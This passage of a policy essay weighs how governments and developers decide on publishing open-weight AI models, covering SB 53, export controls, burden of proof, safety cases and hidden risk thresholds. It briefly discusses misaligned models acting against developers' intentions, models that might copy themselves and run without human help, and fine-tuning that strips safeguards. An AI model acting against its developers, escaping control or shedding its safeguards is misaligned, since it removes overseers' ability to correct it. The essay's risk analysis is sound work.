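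SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk because another chatbot gives the same instructions. Meta's 2026 framework uses a similar baseline.

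SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the framework the developer has published. The law also gives outsiders more to criticise. But it leaves the release decision with the developer and does not let the state block a release on the grounds that the developer's chosen threshold is too lenient.

Some federal politicians are more worried about where open models come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models. The news site The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this reliance a security risk. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American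 open models.

Those measures might protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws, or from depending on a foreign supplier. They require no evidence from the model's developer and would do little about a criminal who downloads the same model. An American open-weight model with equal abilities could be just as useful to that criminal.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 rules for public AI services require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion. These rules apply more directly to a developer's public chatbot than to weights that people run privately, many of them abroad.

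China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warned in the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2025) that open-source models can pass their flaws on to products built with them and can make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The framework is non-binding guidance. The more detailed Chinese proposals for judging an open release come from DeepSeek, Concordia AI and Z.ai.

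This may change. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover a model's publication, but the announcement does not specify what a developer would have to prove.

The UK relies on testing and non-binding advice. The UK AI Security Institute suggests audits, worst-case tests and a checklist for summarising how a developer has managed the risks of an open release. It also suggests that a developer that regrets a release should stop offering downloads and publish a safer replacement. The institute's influence comes from its technical expertise, which lets it run tests like those on Kimi K3 that few other public bodies could run.

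### What a government can still reach

A government can regulate the developers and companies within its reach, but weights published in one country can be used anywhere. If the EU ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw a model, European hosting sites could remove it and European companies could stop using it. But someone in Europe could still download the weights from elsewhere, and a developer with no staff, sales or assets in the EU would have little reason to fear a fine.

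Governments can stop hosted models much more easily than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched off both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). An order could not have shut off a model whose weights were already public.

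Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". One obvious candidate is the moment before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. The US Commerce Department did not use this opportunity in its January 2025 rule, which controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. It abandoned the rule that May.

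After a model is published, a government can still regulate some of the businesses that people need to find or run it. The 64 specialised chips recommended for running Kimi K3 are hard to obtain without a chip supplier or a cloud company, and either might notice a suspicious customer. NIST's draft also gives a role to hosting sites, which can monitor for misuse and set conditions for the models they distribute. These controls would hinder a lone criminal more than a foreign state. They would also work poorly for small models that run on an ordinary computer, and Chinese chips could weaken controls that cover only American ones.

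A national limit on publishing model weights is most effective when that country's developers are ahead. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, so a Chinese law on releasing weights could do more than a European or American one to limit what attackers in Europe or America can download.

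## Who must prove what, and does a threshold come back in?

A government that can stop a release needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is unclear, and so does a developer deciding for itself. The rule assigns the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce evidence, and sets the standard of proof, which is how strong that evidence must be. Whoever carries the burden loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution carries the burden and the standard is high, so a defendant who is probably guilty can still go free.

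### One inconclusive test

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. After a worst-case test, the developer, a regulator and an outside expert all put the chance that the release would cause serious additional harm at 30%. They agree about the test and the estimate, but the decision still depends on the rule about who must prove what.

| Who carries the burden | What they must show | Does a 30% chance of serious harm satisfy this? | Decision |
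|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to stop the release | Harm is more likely than not | No | Release |
| People who want to stop the release | The chance of harm is at least 10% | Yes | Delay |
| The developer | Harm is less likely than not | Yes | Release |
| The developer | The chance of harm is at most 5% | No | Delay |

Most of the public argument is between the rules in the top and bottom rows. The middle rows show that a rule's strictness depends on the standard of proof as well as on who bears the burden. Critics who bear the burden can still win easily if the standard is low enough.

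The burden of proof matters most when nobody has run a good test. A developer can publish an untested model if critics carry the burden, but must keep it private if the developer carries it, even when the standard is low.

Before a model's weights are published, critics usually cannot test it themselves, because the developer has the only copies. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. If outsiders had to prove danger before a release, they would need evidence that only the developer could collect. This is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, whatever the standard of proof.

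### Release unless there is good evidence of harm

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for release by default. Under its proposal, governments could restrict a powerful open model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. The evidence for a restriction would also have to reach "a minimum threshold of confidence".

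The best argument for this position is that withholding models has drawbacks too, and they are easier to foresee than a catastrophe. If the most capable models are always closed, everyone who needs one has to rent it from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. A model's own safeguards are also only one protection among many. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials.

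The essayist adds that a cautious rule can favour closed models even if its wording treats open and closed models alike. A company that hosts its model can control who uses it, so it can comply with licensing or liability rules more easily than a company whose model runs on thousands of strangers' computers.

One reply is that uncertainty about a risk doesn't make the risk low. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere between 1% and 30%, that range is no reason to act as if it were 1%. Good evidence of harm may also arrive only after publication. The essayist's view that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" is out of date, at least for cyberattacks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself.

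The essayist is less permissive than the word "default" suggests. If necessary, governments could require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and document the release decision. Developers would then have to produce evidence, but they would not have to prove that their models were safe.

### Openness only on demonstrated safety

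Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Their best argument is that publication is irreversible. They also warn against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and nobody systematically tracks how close they are to a dangerous level.

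A developer who waits can still publish later, which is valuable if better evidence is on its way. Suppose that a three-month test would show for certain whether the model in the example was dangerous. In the 70% of cases where it is safe, waiting costs three months of benefits. In the other 30%, the developer never publishes, which avoids the harm but gives up all the benefits. If V is the total benefit of releasing now, b the benefit per month and L the harm from a dangerous release, waiting is better when

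0.3L > 0.3V + 0.7 × 3b, or L > V + 7b

The harm would have to exceed the total benefits by more than seven months' worth. That is likely for a model that might help cause a pandemic, but much less likely for one that might lead to slightly more scam emails.

But no such test exists for the most serious harms, so a developer who had to strictly prove safety might never publish a strong model, even one that would do far more good than harm. Waiting also achieves little if someone else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

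Özcan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models. In an opinion piece for Transformer, they suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. This could give researchers much of what they need, but it would not be an open release. For the most capable models, their proposal might lead to the restricted access that the AI Frontiers essayist fears.

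### Accepting deaths now to reduce a later risk

Some people on AI safety forums make an argument that fits neither position. They accept that many people might die if a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons is published, but think publishing it could still reduce the chance of a much larger disaster.

Suppose the release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by 0.3 percentage points. That would add 90,000 expected deaths a year. But outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep more powerful AI systems under control, and a capable public model might make people take the danger from such systems more seriously. If these effects lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points, they would save 800,000 lives in expectation, almost nine years' worth of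 the added pandemic deaths.

The arithmetic is right, but nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of human extinction, or even be sure of its direction, since open weights might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. Much safety research uses small models, so publishing the largest ones may add little. Developers could give safety researchers private access to the weights, which would provide much of the benefit without giving terrorists the model. The people who might die in the pandemic would also have had no say in the decision.

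Even if the argument works, it doesn't justify every release. Releasing a model that could greatly speed up AI research, or copy itself and keep running without human help, might increase the larger risk that release was supposed to reduce. People who accept the argument therefore still need a capability threshold, although a higher one than many company policies set.

### The open letter and Amodei's answer

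These positions clashed publicly in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google joined within days. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

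The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent researchers can find and fix problems that a closed developer might miss. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction.

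Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless as protection against attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights.

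Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's;
- mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone create a pandemic quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted such questions to be settled by testing "rather than be decided in advance".

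The two sides disagreed mainly about whether developers should have a legal duty to produce evidence before release. Neither wanted a ban. The signatories praise testing but do not ask for such a duty. Amodei asks for one but does not say what result should stop a release.

Masnick (2026) was unconvinced. In the rest of the headline to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, he accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a government agency for AI, comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026). He predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

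Delay hurts developers, especially small ones, but a government could reduce it by setting firm deadlines and exempting weaker models, as Amodei suggests. The objection about China is harder to answer. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American testing law might slow American developers and still leave attackers with plenty to download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it faces that risk too.

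Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Masnick notes, has not released any open-weight ones. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that many people use to run open models. Commey explains how such interests can distort decisions in either direction. Withholding a model protects a company's subscription income even if nobody is safer as a result, while publishing one can win users or undercut a competitor and leave other people to suffer the harm from misuse. These interests are a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word, though not to dismiss either side's arguments.

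### Building a case that a release is safe enough

A developer can present that evidence as a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as "publishing this model will not significantly increase successful attacks on company networks", then argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and supplies evidence for each. This structure lets a critic identify exactly which step fails.

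Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, on eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so readers can challenge the list of dangers as well as the evidence about each. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow.

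Several of Anthropic's claims depend on measures it can use only while it controls its models. It monitors their use inside the company, runs them in isolated environments and protects the weights from theft. An open-weight developer would have to support such claims with other arguments.

| What a host can argue | What an open-weight developer could argue instead | What could defeat the replacement |
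|---|---|---|
| Monitoring will catch misuse | The model cannot do the harmful task, even after worst-case training | A more skilled attacker or a later method |
| Filters will block dangerous answers | Nobody can cheaply restore knowledge left out of the training data | One team that restores it and shares the result |
| The company will close abusers' accounts | The relevant attackers already have an equally good substitute | A substitute that costs more or needs better hardware |
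| The company can withdraw the model | Society's defences will hold for as long as the weights are in use | Slow repairs, or new tools that make the model more dangerous |

The last replacement is the hardest to support, because it is a prediction about years of change in other people's technology and behaviour.

The strength of a safety argument also depends on whether all of its points must be right or just one. Suppose a developer relies on four independent points, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the release is safe only when all four are right, the chance that it is safe is about 66%. If any one of them is enough, the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. But real safeguards are rarely independent. The same round of fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals and restore its missing knowledge, so a developer that counted the two as separate protections would be too confident.

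### What each decision-maker should record

A developer cannot supply all the evidence a safety case needs. It knows how its model responds to fine-tuning but not how quickly hospitals install security fixes. Commey therefore lists the minimum evidence for five kinds of decision-maker and the choices open to each.

| Who decides | Evidence to collect | Choices available |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Substitutes available to each group, results of malicious fine-tuning, newly enabled users, the burden safeguards place on honest users, and extreme scenarios | Hosted access, early access for selected users, publication with safeguards, or no publication |
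| Cloud or API provider | Evasion of account controls, concentration of abuse, quality of refusals, refusals of legitimate incident responders, coverage of logs, and moves to other services | Identity checks, usage limits, monitoring, staged access, and emergency access for verified defenders |
| Business choosing a model | Full running costs, location of data, speed, need for customisation, risk of changes by the supplier, and its own security skills | A hosted, private or open-weight model, or a mixture |
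| Security and open-source groups | Time from access to a tested fix, coverage of software maintainers, speed of installation, and any help that reaches attackers | Who gets early access, for how long, and who gets money and support for repairs |
| Regulator or standards body | Substitutes worldwide, market concentration, ability to enforce rules abroad, incidents, and dangers linked to capability | Testing and reporting duties, liability, security standards, or thresholds |

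Commey proposes a written memorandum for the release decision itself. It would specify the period under consideration, the groups affected, and the conditions for reopening the decision. For each group, it would give the probability that the group would have an equivalent model with and without the release, and the evidence for how well the group could turn access into harm or protection.

Nobody has measured how quickly each group finds substitutes, or how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work, so a memorandum written today would contain many guesses. Recording those guesses would still let people check them later against what happened.

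Four events should trigger a new review without waiting for the next generation of models:

- a foreign developer publishes new weights;
- running a model becomes much cheaper;
- people remove the model's safeguards;
- someone fails to put promised protections in place.

A decision to withhold a model is much easier to reverse than a decision to publish one. If a foreign developer releases an equivalent model, a company that withheld its own can publish it the next day. Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer should try to foresee, before publishing, events that would change its decision. It could, for example, assume that versions of a popular model with the refusals removed will soon circulate.

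Commey's memorandum would record a great deal, but he does not ask the developer to state how much risk would have been too much.

### Is there a threshold hidden in the verdict?

That omission leads to the main objection to judging each release on its own evidence. Critics can argue that the developer still uses a threshold and merely avoids stating it:

1. At any given time, a developer has either published a model's weights or not.
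2. Every release of a capable model carries some risk.
3. By publishing, the developer accepts that risk in return for the expected benefits. By withholding, it judges the risk too high.
4. A developer that treats similar cases alike must therefore have a point at which its answer changes from yes to no.
5. If the developer doesn't state that point, outsiders cannot check it, and the developer can move it whenever it wants to publish.

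The first two premises are hard to dispute. Staged release only delays the choice about the weights. Under the third premise, the acceptable risk can vary with the benefits, so the hidden threshold can differ between models. The fourth applies only to developers that decide similar cases alike, but inconsistency is a worse problem than an unstated threshold.

The standard of proof contains just such a threshold. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth B, and with probability p would also cause harm worth L. The expected benefits exceed the expected harm when

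p < B ÷ L

A developer that releases a model only if the chance of harm is below 5% is acting as if the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefits. With a 50% limit, it would be acting as if the harm were only twice as large. An apparent dispute about evidence may therefore be partly about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much openness is worth.

Commey's model also takes the value of a catastrophe as an input, so it cannot settle a disagreement about how large that value is. He finds that when an adversary already has an equivalent model, publishing with safeguards is better than controlled access if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus any increase in opportunistic misuse, exceeds the one-time loss from irreversible release multiplied by a discount rate. The discount rate measures how much less future effects count. With his illustrative figures of 0.38 for the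 loss and 0.35 for the rate, the net gain must be at least 0.13 a year on his scale. Someone who thought the irreversible loss was ten times as large would require ten times the net gain.

### Agreeing on the answer without agreeing on the number

One reply is that reviewers can often agree on a release decision without agreeing on a threshold. Suppose one reviewer would accept a 1% chance of serious harm and another would accept 10%. Both will approve the release if the chance estimated from the record is 0.1% to 0.5%, and both will reject it if the estimate is 30% to 60%. Their disagreement matters only when some of the estimated range falls between 1% and 10%.

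A series of decisions can also reveal a developer's unstated threshold. If a developer releases two models with estimated risks of 2% and 4%, and withholds a third with similar benefits and a risk of 10%, its limit is probably between 4% and 10%. Outsiders could then notice if it later released a model with a risk of 15%. This works only if the developer publishes its estimates and the reasons for them. Outsiders could not make this comparison for DeepSeek, because its safety margin is undisclosed.

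This reply is strongest for easy cases. For a capable open-weight model, the estimate may range from under 1% to over 20%, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last or what attackers will do. How much risk the reviewers will tolerate then matters a great deal.

Another reply is that a single score leaves out facts that should affect the decision. Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". The right decision may differ for two equally capable models if attackers already have a substitute for one, or if defenders can put one to use much faster. Suppose two models do equally well on hacking tests, but one runs on a laptop and the other needs 64 specialised chips. A capability threshold would treat them alike, while a developer who considered each case could publish only the second.

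This is a good argument against deciding by capability alone, but the objection about hidden thresholds still stands. A developer could include the cost of chips, the available substitutes and the speed of defenders in its risk estimate and then compare that estimate with a limit. A developer that judges case by case, without a fixed capability threshold, still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

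### Would a shared threshold do better?

The United Nations panel, a group of 40 scientists appointed to assess AI for governments, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the panel argues in the report that shared, standardised risk thresholds are urgently needed. The panel observes that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but "without standardized evaluation or external verification". Özcan and colleagues also want standards with clear thresholds for open release.

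Honest, detailed records can't prevent two developers from reaching opposite decisions on the same evidence, because one may be willing to accept more risk. With open weights, the more permissive developer effectively decides for everyone. A shared threshold could solve this problem by holding both to the same limit, so the cautious developer would no longer lose users to the other just for being cautious.

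The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. An agreed warning level could help, because governments could act when a model reached it without first arguing about whether the evidence of harm was complete.

But a threshold depends on reliable measurement, and the panel itself describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped. The AI Frontiers essayist also warns that developers face a sudden jump in legal uncertainty when a model crosses an arbitrary threshold.

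These objections are weaker against a threshold that only determines which models need close examination. Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" implies such a threshold, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the current frontier. If the threshold is too low, developers waste time and money on unnecessary tests. If it is too high, a dangerous model may go unexamined, but governments can lower the threshold for later models. Governments could therefore agree on a rough threshold for testing before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

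A shared limit on risk would be harder to apply. In the earlier example of uncertain safeguards, the open-weight developer's estimate ranged from 28 to 91 cases of misuse a year. If governments agreed that no release should cause more than 50 a year, the developer could cite the lower figure to justify publishing, and a regulator could cite the higher one to object. Governments would also have to agree on who must narrow the range, and on which end counts if nobody can.
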